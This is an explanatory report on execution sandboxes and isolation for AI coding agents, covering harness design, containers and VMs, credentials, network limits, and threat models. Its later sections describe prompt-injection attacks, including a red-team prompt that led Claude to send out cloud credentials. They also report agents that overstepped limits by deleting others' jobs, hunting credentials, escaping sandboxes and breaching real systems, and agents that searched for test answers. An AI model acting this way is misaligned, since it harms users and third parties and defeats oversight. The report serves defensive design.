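# Execution infrastructure and isolation requirements for autonomous AI agents

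## What a runtime environment for an AI agent is

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The agent's runtime environment is the computer, or the isolated part of one, where those actions take effect, along with the services that create it, supply its files, connect it to a network and shut it down. For an agent that writes software, the actions are mostly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and edits to files, so the environment needs a disk, a processor, programming tools and often internet access. The model can get a command wrong, and an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or code repository that the agent reads. The environment therefore also needs limits, and one that has them is called a sandbox.

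Access to a computer can help a language model with more than programming. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models a plain Linux sandbox with a command line, a file editor and Python, and compared their results with and without it. GPT-5's score in mathematics rose from 87.8 to 97.9, but its score in biomedicine fell by 6.8 points, and a small model, Qwen3-4B, dropped from 46.0 to 32.5 in mathematics. The models date from 2025, so the sizes of these effects are probably out of date, but the losses suggest that a computer helps only a model that can use one.

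### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a function that misreads dates. The agent has edited the function and now needs to run the project's tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows, and other agents work in much the same way.

1. The harness, which is the program around the model, sends a prompt to the model service, usually on the provider's own servers. The prompt holds the developer's request, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool. In Codex, the description of the shell tool has fields for a command, a working directory and a time limit.
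2. The model returns a tool call instead of an answer. This is a short piece of structured text that names the shell tool and gives the command, here `pytest tests/test_dates.py`.
3. The harness receives the request. It may compare the command with a set of rules or ask the developer to approve it, and then it passes the command to the sandbox.
4. A small program inside the sandbox starts the command. In OpenSandbox, the open-source platform that the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (2026) describes, that program is `execd`. The tests run, and one of them fails on 29 February.
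5. The output travels back to the harness, which appends it to the prompt.
6. The model reads the longer prompt and requests something new, perhaps the lines of the file where the test failed. Had every test passed, it would have written a closing message to the developer, and the loop would have stopped.

The model only proposes tool calls, and other software has to execute them, as Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) explain in *From model to agent*, which describes the environment that OpenAI hosts for developers. Their system can run several proposed commands at once. It also shortens long output to a cap that the model sets, keeping the beginning and the end and marking where text was removed. Without a cap, one verbose test run could fill much of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before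 it answers the user.

The text returned in step 5 is the model's only information about the sandbox. If the sandbox is lost between two calls, the prompt will still contain text about an edited file that no longer exists.

A sandbox also does not always cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers (programs that offer tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard) must enforce their own limits. A buyer told that an agent "runs in a sandbox" should therefore ask which tools the sandbox covers.

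### The parts around the loop

The harness passes messages, and *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of agent design by Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), also makes it responsible for ordering the steps, validating outputs and managing failures. Builders disagree about whether the harness belongs inside or outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted agent service first ran the harness, the session log and the sandbox in a single container. If the container failed, the session was lost. Code written by the model also ran alongside access credentials, so an attacker could obtain them with a prompt injection that got the model to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving a string. If a container fails, the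 failure appears as a failed tool call, and the model can decide to retry in a new container.

OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* favours the same split and describes the combined design as convenient for prototypes. Willison (2026) reached the same conclusion for laptops in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, arguing that an agent outside the sandbox cannot modify itself or its immediate surroundings and that the boundary is easier to audit.

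Running an agent's loop inside the sandbox also has a security advantage. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran its whole loop in a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that no program outside could let a command skip the sandbox, so neither a tired user nor a persuasive attacker could obtain an exception. Anthropic gave up this design for reliability, because the agent could not respond at all if the virtual machine failed to start. Code still runs inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic judges the loss of security to be minimal.

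The sandbox starts from a disk image, a saved set of files containing an operating system's programs, programming languages and any packages the builder chose. A network gateway allows or blocks each connection between the sandbox and the internet. A credential store keeps passwords and access tokens where the agent's code cannot read them. In the hosted containers that Xu and colleagues describe, the model and the container receive only placeholders, which the gateway replaces with the real secrets in requests to approved destinations.

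The fourth part is the scheduler, which creates and destroys sandboxes. In OpenSandbox, a server checks each request and passes it either to Docker, which runs containers on a single machine, or to Kubernetes, which manages them across a cluster. The server deletes the sandbox when the work ends or its time runs out. A scheduler need not provide isolation itself. Chico de Guzman notes in *How to Run AI Coding Agents on Kubernetes* that Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that pauses, resumes and deletes agents' environments, leaves isolation to the underlying technology the operator chooses.

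### Processes, kernels, containers and virtual machines

When the sandbox starts `pytest` in step 4, the operating system creates a process, which is a running program with its own share of memory. The process cannot read the disk by itself. To open `tests/test_dates.py`, it makes a system call, which the Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the process may read the file, then fetches the contents and passes them to the process. A process also has to make system calls to open a network connection or start another program.

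On a laptop with no sandbox, the process has the developer's permissions, so the kernel would let it open a file of saved passwords as well as the test file.

A container limits what the process can access. NIST (2017), the US standards agency, describes containers as a form of operating system virtualization combined with the packaging of application software. The kernel gives `pytest` a private file tree made from the disk image, a private list of processes and a private network connection. The password file is not in that tree. But the system call still goes to the host machine's kernel, which every other container on that machine also uses, so a flaw in that kernel can expose all of them.

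A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. When `pytest` opens the test file, this second kernel handles the request and reads the file from a virtual disk. Beneath the virtual machines, a hypervisor divides the real processor and memory among them and keeps them apart. Claude Cowork, for example, runs the code that the agent writes in a Linux virtual machine, using Apple's hypervisor on a Mac and Microsoft's Hyper-V on Windows.

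According to SecureLayer7, a security firm, the hypervisor isolates a virtual machine with hardware enforcement, while a container relies on the kernel's configuration, which gives weaker isolation but a faster start. The firm suggests combining the two, with virtual machines as the outer boundary and containers inside. Userspace kernels such as gVisor fall between the two and handle most of a container's system calls before they reach the host.

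### Code runners and stateful sandboxes

Some tasks need a computer only briefly. For example, a user uploads a table of sales and asks for the average. The model writes ten lines of Python, and a code runner executes the script, returns the average and deletes everything. Because no data has to be kept between runs, a failed run can just be repeated.

Fixing the date bug, by contrast, requires a stateful sandbox, which keeps its files, and sometimes its running programs, for the length of the task. The agent edits a file in one call and tests it in the next, and the packages it installed at the start must still be there an hour later. OpenAI advises developers to use a stateful sandbox when the work involves a directory of documents, produces files for later inspection, runs a service that someone needs to open, or stops for a person's review and then resumes. For a short answer that needs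 no lasting workspace, it advises calling the model without one.

Many products fall between stateful and stateless. In Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, the sandbox keeps files from one call to the next, but they disappear when the session ends. It is therefore useful to know how long an environment's state lasts and what ends it.

### The sandbox and the application under test

Suppose the date function belongs to an online shop with a website, a database and a queue of orders. The agent can run the function's own tests in the sandbox, but it needs the whole shop running somewhere to find out whether the checkout page shows the right delivery date.

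Chico de Guzman calls that second place the application environment and argues for keeping it out of the sandbox. The usual first design combines the two by running Docker inside the agent's container to start every service of the shop. This requires a privileged container, which has full access to the host machine according to Docker's documentation. Such a container is poorly suited to running unchecked code unless the operator adds a stronger boundary, such as a virtual machine. The alternative design gives each agent a namespace (a named compartment of a Kubernetes cluster) and credentials that work only there. The agent has the cluster build and start the shop there, then reads the test results and logs.

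Chico de Guzman is a co-founder of Okteto, whose software does this job, and offers no measurements to support the claims that the split is faster to start and yields better work. The point about privileges does not depend on such measurements. De Guzman also grants that the combined design is the simplest choice for a small application, or for tests that use stand-ins for the real services. With the split, an agent that has credentials for the second environment can damage it however tight the sandbox is, so the permissions on the namespace become part of the security boundary.

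### Who runs these environments

Chat products run on their operators' servers. Claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on dedicated machines, and Anthropic describes the main concern as protecting its infrastructure and isolating customers from each other. The user's computer is not at risk, because no code runs there.

A coding agent on a laptop puts the user's computer at risk. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works with the developer's own files, command line and network. The options in Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* range from a light sandbox around each command to a separate virtual machine. Willison built three prototypes that send every command from Claude Code, Codex or the agent Pi into a small Linux system that can access only the folders the user has chosen.

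Cloud coding agents run on rented machines. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the steps of a Codex task. The service prepares a container with the repository at the right version and runs the customer's setup scripts, which can use the internet and any secrets the customer has supplied. It then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off internet access before the agent starts. The agent runs commands in a loop, then returns an answer and a list of its changes. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes similar setup scripts and network settings for Claude Code. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* covers machines that the company prepares in the background, so that the tools are already installed when an agent starts.

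A customer can also buy the parts separately. OpenAI runs both the harness and the sandbox for its *Agents API*, but customers can connect their own sandbox instead. The service then sends commands to that sandbox and collects the results. OpenAI warns these customers that agents sharing one environment can reach the same files and credentials. Other firms, including Docker, rent out only the sandbox. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes Docker's service as running coding agents in microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly.

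Laboratories use sandboxes on a larger scale to train and evaluate models. Cheng and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks inside the sandbox and training strengthens whatever behavior led to good outcomes. Programming tasks often need a separate disk image each, and the team cites up to 6 terabytes of images for thousands of tasks. The team instead used one shared image of about 1.1 gigabytes and let the models install anything else they needed. This saves storage but reduces control, because a model that installs its own tools needs a way to fetch them, usually over the internet.

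### What the environment has to provide

The date bug shows what all these operators need. The project's tests may include code that no one on the team has read, so the environment must isolate them from the host and from other customers. Installing a package requires a network connection, which could also carry the shop's source code out, so the operator must control where traffic goes. The agent has to fetch the repository and send back its changes without holding a password that it could leak. The sandbox must start fast because a developer is waiting, and its state must survive breaks in the work and machine crashes. A laboratory that runs the same task thousands of times needs all of this at an affordable price per run. Because the agent may work unwatched for hours, someone must be able to stop it while it is running and find out afterwards what it did.

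## How an agent's needs differ from a human programmer's

Programmers used remote computers before agents did. A cloud development environment is a workspace on a company's server or a rented one, with the code, tools and dependencies already in place, which a programmer opens from an editor or a browser. Its main attraction is reliability. Beck (2022), a programmer, described joining a company and finding the laptop's setup broken every few days, which usually took up a senior colleague's time. A prebuilt workspace gives everyone the same starting state, and if today's version fails, a programmer can load yesterday's. A reader pointed out in a comment under the article that Beck had invested in Gitpod, which sold such workspaces.

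GitHub Codespaces, GitHub's workspace service, illustrates the kind of user these products are designed for. GitHub gives each codespace a new virtual machine, lets it connect out to the internet, and advises people to open only code they know and trust. A codespace stops after 30 minutes of inactivity by default. GitHub raised the maximum to four hours because many users wanted a workspace to last the working day, according to *Codespaces now have a configurable idle timeout*. The company's bug bounty rules treat heavy processor or disk use inside one's own codespace as a billing matter. The typical user is a known employee with one or a few workspaces, who logs in with lasting credentials, sits in front of an editor for hours and notices when something breaks.

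An agent's sandbox differs on most of these points.

| | Programmer's workspace | Agent's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The programmer | A person's message, an alert, a schedule or another agent |
| How many run at once | One or a few per person | Hundreds or thousands per company |
| Lifetime | A working day at a time, for weeks | One task, lasting minutes to weeks |
| Idle periods | Meetings, meals, nights | Waits for the model, test results and reviewers |
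| Tolerable start delay | A short wait, a few times a day | Seconds if a person is waiting, longer if not |
| Trust in the occupant | High | Low, because hostile text can redirect an agent |
| Credentials | The programmer's own, long-lasting | Short-lived and limited to the task |
| Network | Broad outbound access | An allowlist |
| Interface | An editor on screen | Shell commands and other tool calls, plus a view for people |
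| State between sessions | Files, including unfinished edits | Nothing, or files, processes and the conversation |
| Who notices trouble | The programmer, quickly | Possibly nobody, unless software reports it |

### Starting, running and waiting

At the payments company Stripe, engineers usually start an agent by tagging it in a Slack conversation. Stripe's *Minions* also describes tickets for unreliable tests that include a button to have an agent fix them. At Ramp, a finance software company, agents start work without a person's request. A thousand AI-generated monitors watch its live systems, and an agent investigates the alerts and proposes fixes, though an engineer reviews every change. A platform for agents therefore has to let a program create a workspace, and the operator has to decide who may trigger that program. GitHub's cloud agent, Copilot, accepts work only from people with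 write access to the repository, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

Agents need more workspaces because each takes little of a person's attention, so one person can run several at once. Ramp's *Why We Built Our Own Background Agent* describes staff sending several versions of one prompt to separate sessions to see which gives the best result. Landgraf (2026), a co-founder of the cloud workspace company Ona, reports in *The last year of localhost* hearing from many teams that three working copies of a large repository made a laptop unusable, since each copy needs its own databases and running services.

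How long an environment must last varies more for agents than for people. Copilot gets a temporary environment for each task, and GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* recommends that customers who supply their own machines use each one for a single job. By contrast, Ma's *What we’ve learned building cloud agents* describes agents at the code-editor company Cursor whose runs span days or weeks.

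An agent spends much of a long run waiting, first for automated tests on a change it has proposed and then for a reviewer. Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) puts these gaps at minutes, hours and sometimes days. A timeout that counts only a person's typing as activity could stop an agent in the middle of a long job, and the operator would pay for half an hour of idle machine time after every step that needs a reviewer. Agents also use processor and memory in bursts, which affects how many sandboxes fit on one machine.

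Agents and human programmers differ less in their need for fast startup than one might expect. Stripe set its 10-second startup target for human engineers. Ramp wanted sessions to start in seconds because its staff would otherwise have kept using agents on their laptops. When a monitoring system starts an agent at three in the morning, a one-minute delay probably does little harm.

### Trust, credentials and network

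Landgraf considers a shared kernel an acceptable risk for human developers, whom the company trusts, but not for agents, because planted instructions can make an agent act against the company.

A programmer's computer also accumulates credentials. The blog ramimac.me, which argues for cloud workspaces but has no product to sell, warns against running agents next to the folder where Amazon's command-line tools keep cloud keys. There are two main ways to give an agent access. GitHub issues Copilot a separate token, restricts its pushes to branches with a special prefix, and stops the person who requested the work from approving it. Cognition has each session inherit the permissions of the engineer who started it. Inheritance fits a company's existing access rules, but it lets an agent started by a senior engineer reach everything that engineer can.

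GitHub's network defaults reflect the same difference in trust. A codespace can connect out to the internet, while a firewall limits Copilot to an allowlist that includes the usual sources of software packages. GitHub says unexpected behavior or malicious instructions could otherwise lead the agent to send code to an outside server. It also warns that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps, and that a sophisticated attack may get past it.

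### Interface, saved state and unnoticed failures

An agent can run the same commands as a programmer, but it lacks the unwritten knowledge of which ones to run. Hogan and Saripalli, in *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, describe preparing Cursor's own repository for agents. Most of Cursor's programmers used Macs, so the team first made its scripts work on Linux. The agents were still bad at running the code, because this took many commands and options that people had learned from each other. Written instructions helped only a little. The team then built one command-line program that starts every service, restarts long builds when they fail and includes help text for its options. After that, the agents could run the code reliably.

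People still need access to the agent's workspace. Ramp's sandboxes include a browser-based editor for manual changes and a desktop that staff can watch.

Microsoft's *The Codespace lifecycle* explains that a codespace keeps uncommitted changes (edits the programmer has not yet recorded in the project's history), so a person can return to the same files. GitHub's *What’s new in Codespaces for Organizations* set a default of 30 days before deletion, with a warning email the day before. An agent's conversation may survive even when its machine is lost. A Cursor user, durden, reported such a case in *Cloud Agent running for >1 hour just disappeared*. Cursor's staff found that the company had lost the virtual machine mid-session and rebuilt it from a snapshot. The service restored the conversation and the agent carried on, but its running processes and uncommitted files were gone. Cursor advised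 committing work often.

Many failures are less obvious than that one. If a setup step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work in whatever environment it has. Cursor's *Development environments for your cloud agents* describes a similar fallback to a basic disk image, with clear warnings. A programmer who found the database missing would stop and fix it, but an agent may write the code anyway and leave it untested. Ma reports that an incomplete environment often produces no error message, only slightly worse work, which is easy to blame on the model.

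An agent that stops to ask for permission can sit unnoticed for hours. Cursor therefore prompts its cloud agents to act more independently than those on laptops. This reduces waiting but gives people fewer chances to catch mistakes, so the sandbox's other limits matter more. Cursor has also added a second agent, Cloud Doctor, that periodically looks for broken environments and proposes repairs.

### What an agent needs as much as a programmer does

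Like a programmer, the agent fixing the online shop's date function needs the repository, the right versions of its packages, a command that runs the tests and a running copy of the shop.

Landgraf describes teams whose agents pick up tickets and write code but cannot run the application, so the code looks right but is untested. Copilot can sometimes work out the dependencies by trial and error, but GitHub calls this slow and unreliable, and Copilot may be unable to access private packages. Ma names a full development environment as the biggest factor in the quality of a cloud agent's output. Cursor has an interest in this claim because it sells such environments, but the mechanism is clear, since an agent has to run a test to learn from its result.

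Internal services are the hardest item to supply safely. Khare and Bichard (2026) argue in *Ona is the background agent infra Ramp had to build* that agents should run inside the company's network, where they can reach its databases, documentation and test systems. Landgraf adds that a company can attach one cloud role to the machine and give the agent access to everything relevant at once. This is convenient, but it could let a misled agent do widespread damage. Stripe's arrangement is safer because its agents work with the code, the tests and the services under development in a test network without real user data.

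### How five companies built theirs

Stripe runs its agents on devboxes, the virtual machines rented from Amazon on which its engineers already wrote most of their code. It keeps a pool of them ready, with the repositories copied, the caches filled and the background services running, so a person or an agent can get one within 10 seconds. Many engineers use one devbox per task and may have half a dozen running at once. A devbox cannot reach production services, real user data or arbitrary internet addresses, so Stripe lets its agents work without asking for permission.

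The harness, however, was new, adapted from goose, an open-source agent from the company Block. Stripe concentrated on unattended work, where no one is there to interrupt or steer the agent. Fixed code handles predictable steps such as style checks and pushing the changes, and the model handles the rest. The work goes to a person after at most two rounds of the full automated tests. Stripe also added controls to stop agents from doing damage through its central collection of nearly 500 tools, many of which reach systems outside the devbox.

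In February 2026, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 pull requests a week that its agents had written entirely. A pull request is a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the main code. Stripe does not sell development environments, so its account is the most useful one here for the case for reuse. Its unattended agents were still a small part of its AI use. Stripe's *Developer keynote* counted over 57,000 other pull requests created with AI assistance in March. At 1,300 a week, the unattended agents would have added fewer than 6,000 that month.

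Ramp built a new environment for its agent, Inspect. Each session runs in a sandbox from the cloud company Modal, with the databases, message queues and other services that an engineer would have locally. Every 30 minutes, a scheduled job copies the repositories, installs the dependencies, runs the first builds and saves the files. A new session starts from the latest saved copy, so it has at most half an hour of changes to fetch (Workman, 2026, *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal*). Ramp keeps the state of each conversation in a separate Cloudflare service (InfoQ, 2026).

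The reported share of Ramp's merged pull requests that came from Inspect rose quickly in 2026. It was 30% in ramimac.me's account from early in the year, over half in Workman's from February, and three quarters in Linear's later customer story, *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs*. Modal and Linear both supply Ramp and use these figures to sell their products. Workman writes in one place that Inspect "writes" half of the changes and in another that it starts them, which could be quite different amounts of work.

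Ona began as Gitpod, which sold cloud workspaces for human programmers. InfoQ's *Gitpod Rebrands to Ona* (2025) reported its shift toward agents that September, when Ona said 2 million developers had used its workspaces. The company uses a Dev Container file, an open format that lists a project's base image, tools and startup commands, so one file can define both a programmer's workspace and an agent's. But Ona had changed the infrastructure that runs these environments. It had stopped relying on Kubernetes, rewritten its architecture with AI in mind, starting in late 2023, and put every environment in its own virtual machine. It also gives each environment short-lived credentials and monitors its activity at the kernel level.

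Ona reported that its agent co-authored 60% of its merged pull requests in one week around the start of September 2025, and authored 88.5% in a week of February 2026. In *Ona is joining OpenAI*, Landgraf says weekly agent sessions among Ona's customers grew 13-fold in the first months of 2026, but gives no starting number. OpenAI completed its purchase of Ona on 10 August 2026. OpenAI said Codex's most valuable work was taking hours or days, and Ona's technology would let that work continue in a customer's own cloud after the user closed their laptop.

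Cognition designed the infrastructure for its product, Devin, for agents from the start. Each session runs in its own microVM, which is saved in full during long waits and restored afterwards. The microVMs took over a year to engineer, and the system that prepares, assigns and recovers thousands of them took more than nine months. Cognition's *The Cost of Building Cloud Agents* (2026) uses this history to argue that most companies should buy agent infrastructure rather than build it. Cognition thinks Stripe's route looks easy because Stripe had finished the hard part before agents arrived. That is a fair reading of Stripe's own account, though it also suits Cognition's business.

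Cursor's first cloud service reused a design made for laptops. Worker machines picked up agents and ran their loops to the end, and the service was often only about 90% reliable. The company then moved the loop to Temporal, software that records a job's progress and resumes it after a failure. Ma reports that this change alone raised reliability above 99%. The loop, the machine and the conversation are now separate, so one can fail without ending the others. Cloud agents wrote about 10% of the pull requests merged into Cursor's main repository in December 2025 and over 40% by May 2026. Hogan and Saripalli later put the share at more than half.

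These percentages show how far each company has adopted its own agents. Models improved over the same months, so the percentages don't isolate the environment's contribution. A merged pull request can also be anything from a one-line correction to a new feature.

### One environment for both, or a separate one for agents

Stripe's argument for having agents and engineers share an environment is that "if it's good for humans, it's good for LLMs, too". There is only one set of dependencies to maintain, and when engineers fix a broken build, they fix it for the agents too. A person can also take over an agent's half-finished task without rebuilding anything. Landgraf and ramimac.me both observe that companies with standard workspaces were among the first to get unattended agents working at scale. However, they picked their examples from the successes, and companies with standard workspaces also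 tend to have strong engineering teams, so the workspaces may be only part of the reason.

Cloudflare, which sells cloud infrastructure, disagrees. Kozlov writes in *Welcome to Agents Week* that every layer of today's cloud "assumes a human is watching" and that agents need building blocks made for them. Cognition argues more specifically that agents run untrusted code, wait for days, start by the hundred and need permissions and audit records for each session. A workspace with a 30-minute timeout and a programmer's lasting credentials handles these requirements poorly.

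Cognition's security argument is mainly against containers. Codespaces and Stripe's devboxes already run on virtual machines, so a platform built for human programmers can meet the security requirement. Long waits are a better reason for special infrastructure, but only for some work. Cognition grants that a single-pass agent is enough for limited jobs such as updating dependencies.

The companies' designs differ less than their slogans suggest. Ona argues for one environment for programmers and agents, yet it rebuilt its platform before offering it to agents. GitHub already had Codespaces but runs Copilot on GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs. Cursor built special infrastructure for agents, then spent months making the inside of each machine resemble a programmer's setup. None of them reports running the same tasks in both kinds of environment, so the choice rests on their experience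 and on how the environments work. On that evidence, a company should use the same disk image, setup scripts and test commands for programmers and agents, but expect to change how workspaces start, stop, connect and hold credentials.

### Testing whether an existing platform will do

Hogan and Saripalli suggest asking whether agents have the tools and data a developer would have, whether they can find instructions that match how developers really work, and whether they can test the main functions of the product. Those questions establish whether an agent could do useful work. Someone who wants to reuse a workspace platform also has to find out whether it can run agents unattended. A trial on one real repository can answer most of this in a few days:

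1. Have a program create 20 workspaces at once, run the full tests in each and delete them, with nobody logged in.
2. Check that each workspace has a boundary the company would accept around a stranger's code.
3. Remove every personal credential and block all but the necessary network destinations, then run the tests again.
4. Leave a task waiting overnight for a reviewer, and see whether it resumes with its files and what the wait cost.
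5. Break a setup step on purpose, and see whether anyone finds out.

If the first step fails, the company's workspaces depend on people, and automating their setup will help its programmers too. If the second or third step fails, unattended agents should stay off the platform until someone fixes the problem. The fourth step matters only for long tasks, since a short one can start again from the beginning. If the fifth step fails, a team can often fix the problem by adding alerts around the existing platform.

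If the platform fails most of the test, the work needed to replace it depends on how much the company builds itself. Ramp's engineers built a first version of Inspect in two weeks using rented sandboxes. Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory* reports that about five people now own the system and more than 150 engineers have contributed to it.

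## Deciding what the environment must protect against

Before choosing between containers and virtual machines, a team should write a threat model, which lists what the agent could damage, what might cause the damage, which limit would prevent it and how to check that the limit works. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain recommend this step in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), along with using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that last piece of advice would exclude most coding agents, since a company's source code is usually sensitive. A company that uses one anyway needs to record the risks it has accepted.

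### What an agent can damage

For most sandboxes the list of assets has six entries:

- the host, which is the machine that runs the sandbox, with its other programs and files
- other tenants, whose sandboxes run on the same machines
- internal services, such as databases and release systems on the company's network
- credentials, including passwords, access tokens and signing keys
- user data, both what users hand to the agent and what the company already stores
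- third parties, who have no connection with the operator or the user

It is easy to forget that an agent can harm third parties. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

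The blast radius is everything that a misbehaving agent, or the code it runs, could damage or disclose. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training reduces the likelihood, and a sandbox mainly reduces the damage. The threat model should therefore state the worst case for each asset, even if that case is unlikely.

### Three sources of harm

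Anthropic distinguishes between user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers. Misuse can be careless as well as malicious, for instance when a user tells the agent to skip a check they find annoying.

Model misbehavior means a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from its incident log. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Another agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials. Anthropic calls such behavior overeager, because the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user never authorized.

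External attackers can exploit ordinary software flaws in the sandbox or the harness. They can also use prompt injection, where they place instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, and the model follows them. The model receives the user's request and the bug report as one stretch of text, and according to the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, it does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The agency compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

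Filters and training help, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which resemble attempts to manipulate a person. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker. Some callers will deceive the worker, so the employer caps the refunds the worker can give.

Newer models resist attacks much better than older ones. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. An attacker could make that many attempts by filing a hundred bug reports, which anyone can do. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against newer Claude models with automatic review switched on. However, the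 evaluators had tuned those attacks against Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would tune them against the model in use.

Some combinations of access make prompt injection much more dangerous. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) similarly limits an unsupervised agent session to two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

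### Approving actions and limiting what is possible

An operator can have someone approve each risky action, or can restrict the environment so that the worst actions fail no matter who requests them. Claude Code began with approval: it could read files freely but asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network.

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and its article on auto mode gives a newer figure of 97%. Both figures count clicks, and most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless.

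An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but people still seem to get worse at reviewing prompts as they see more of them. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so people may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

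Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that limits which files a command can change and which network addresses it can reach. Commands within those limits run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped. The article says the sandbox needs both kinds of limit because a misled agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and one that can change unprotected files could alter the system around it to regain network access.

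Auto mode replaces the human approver with a second model that reviews risky actions before they run. The review caught about 83% of overeager actions, but Anthropic tested it on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The review also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. Auto mode did better in the experiment with paid testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands.

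On this evidence, automatic review is better than a tired person at approving actions, though Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems. Automatic review can also fail in new ways. Willison discusses a case from August 2026 in which the reviewer let a malicious process start, then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. Willison concludes that unattended agents need a sandbox, restricted network access and no exposed credentials.

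An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 exposed a weakness in every kind of approval. A researcher testing the company's defenses sent an employee a prompt that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude disclosed the credentials in 24 of the 25 times Anthropic ran the prompt.

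The model's defenses are designed to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. An employee who trusted the sender would probably have approved the step too. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped it, either by limiting file access to keep the credentials out of reach or by limiting network access to block the transfer. By August, auto mode had a rule against approving any transfer of secrets to outside addresses. That rule might catch the same prompt today, but a model still has to recognize the transfer, and an earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

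With containment, operators must configure each new tool or destination, and some tasks no longer work. A sensible policy is to block whatever the task never needs and require human approval only for the few consequential actions it does need, such as merging a change.

### Why a more capable model can need a stronger boundary

A more capable model makes fewer obvious errors, so people give it more access. Suppose an older model fails in one task out of 100, and each failure takes an hour to repair. Its successor fails in one task out of 1,000 but can write to the live database, where a failure takes 1,000 hours to repair. The expected repair time per task has risen from 36 seconds to an hour.

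More capable models are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task and has seen them search a project's history for answers to a coding test. A boundary that contained a weaker model may have held only because that model never found the gap.

Better judgment by the models could offset some of this. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), only the newest model stopped after recognizing that its target was real. By then it had scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. Three incidents are too few to establish a trend, and an operator should not count on a model stopping in time.

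### A worked example: an agent that reads public issues

Suppose the online shop from the earlier sections publishes its date-handling code as an open-source project. Anyone can file an issue, which is a public bug report or request. An agent reads each new issue, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request.

By Meta's rule, this agent already has two of the three properties, because it reads untrusted text and publishes its results. It should therefore have no access to private data or sensitive systems. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a system for such agents built on a similarly pessimistic assumption, that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has. GitHub gives the agent no secrets and only read access to the repository. The system holds the agent's proposed changes until the agent has finished. Separate software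 then filters them and limits their number, for example to three pull requests per run.

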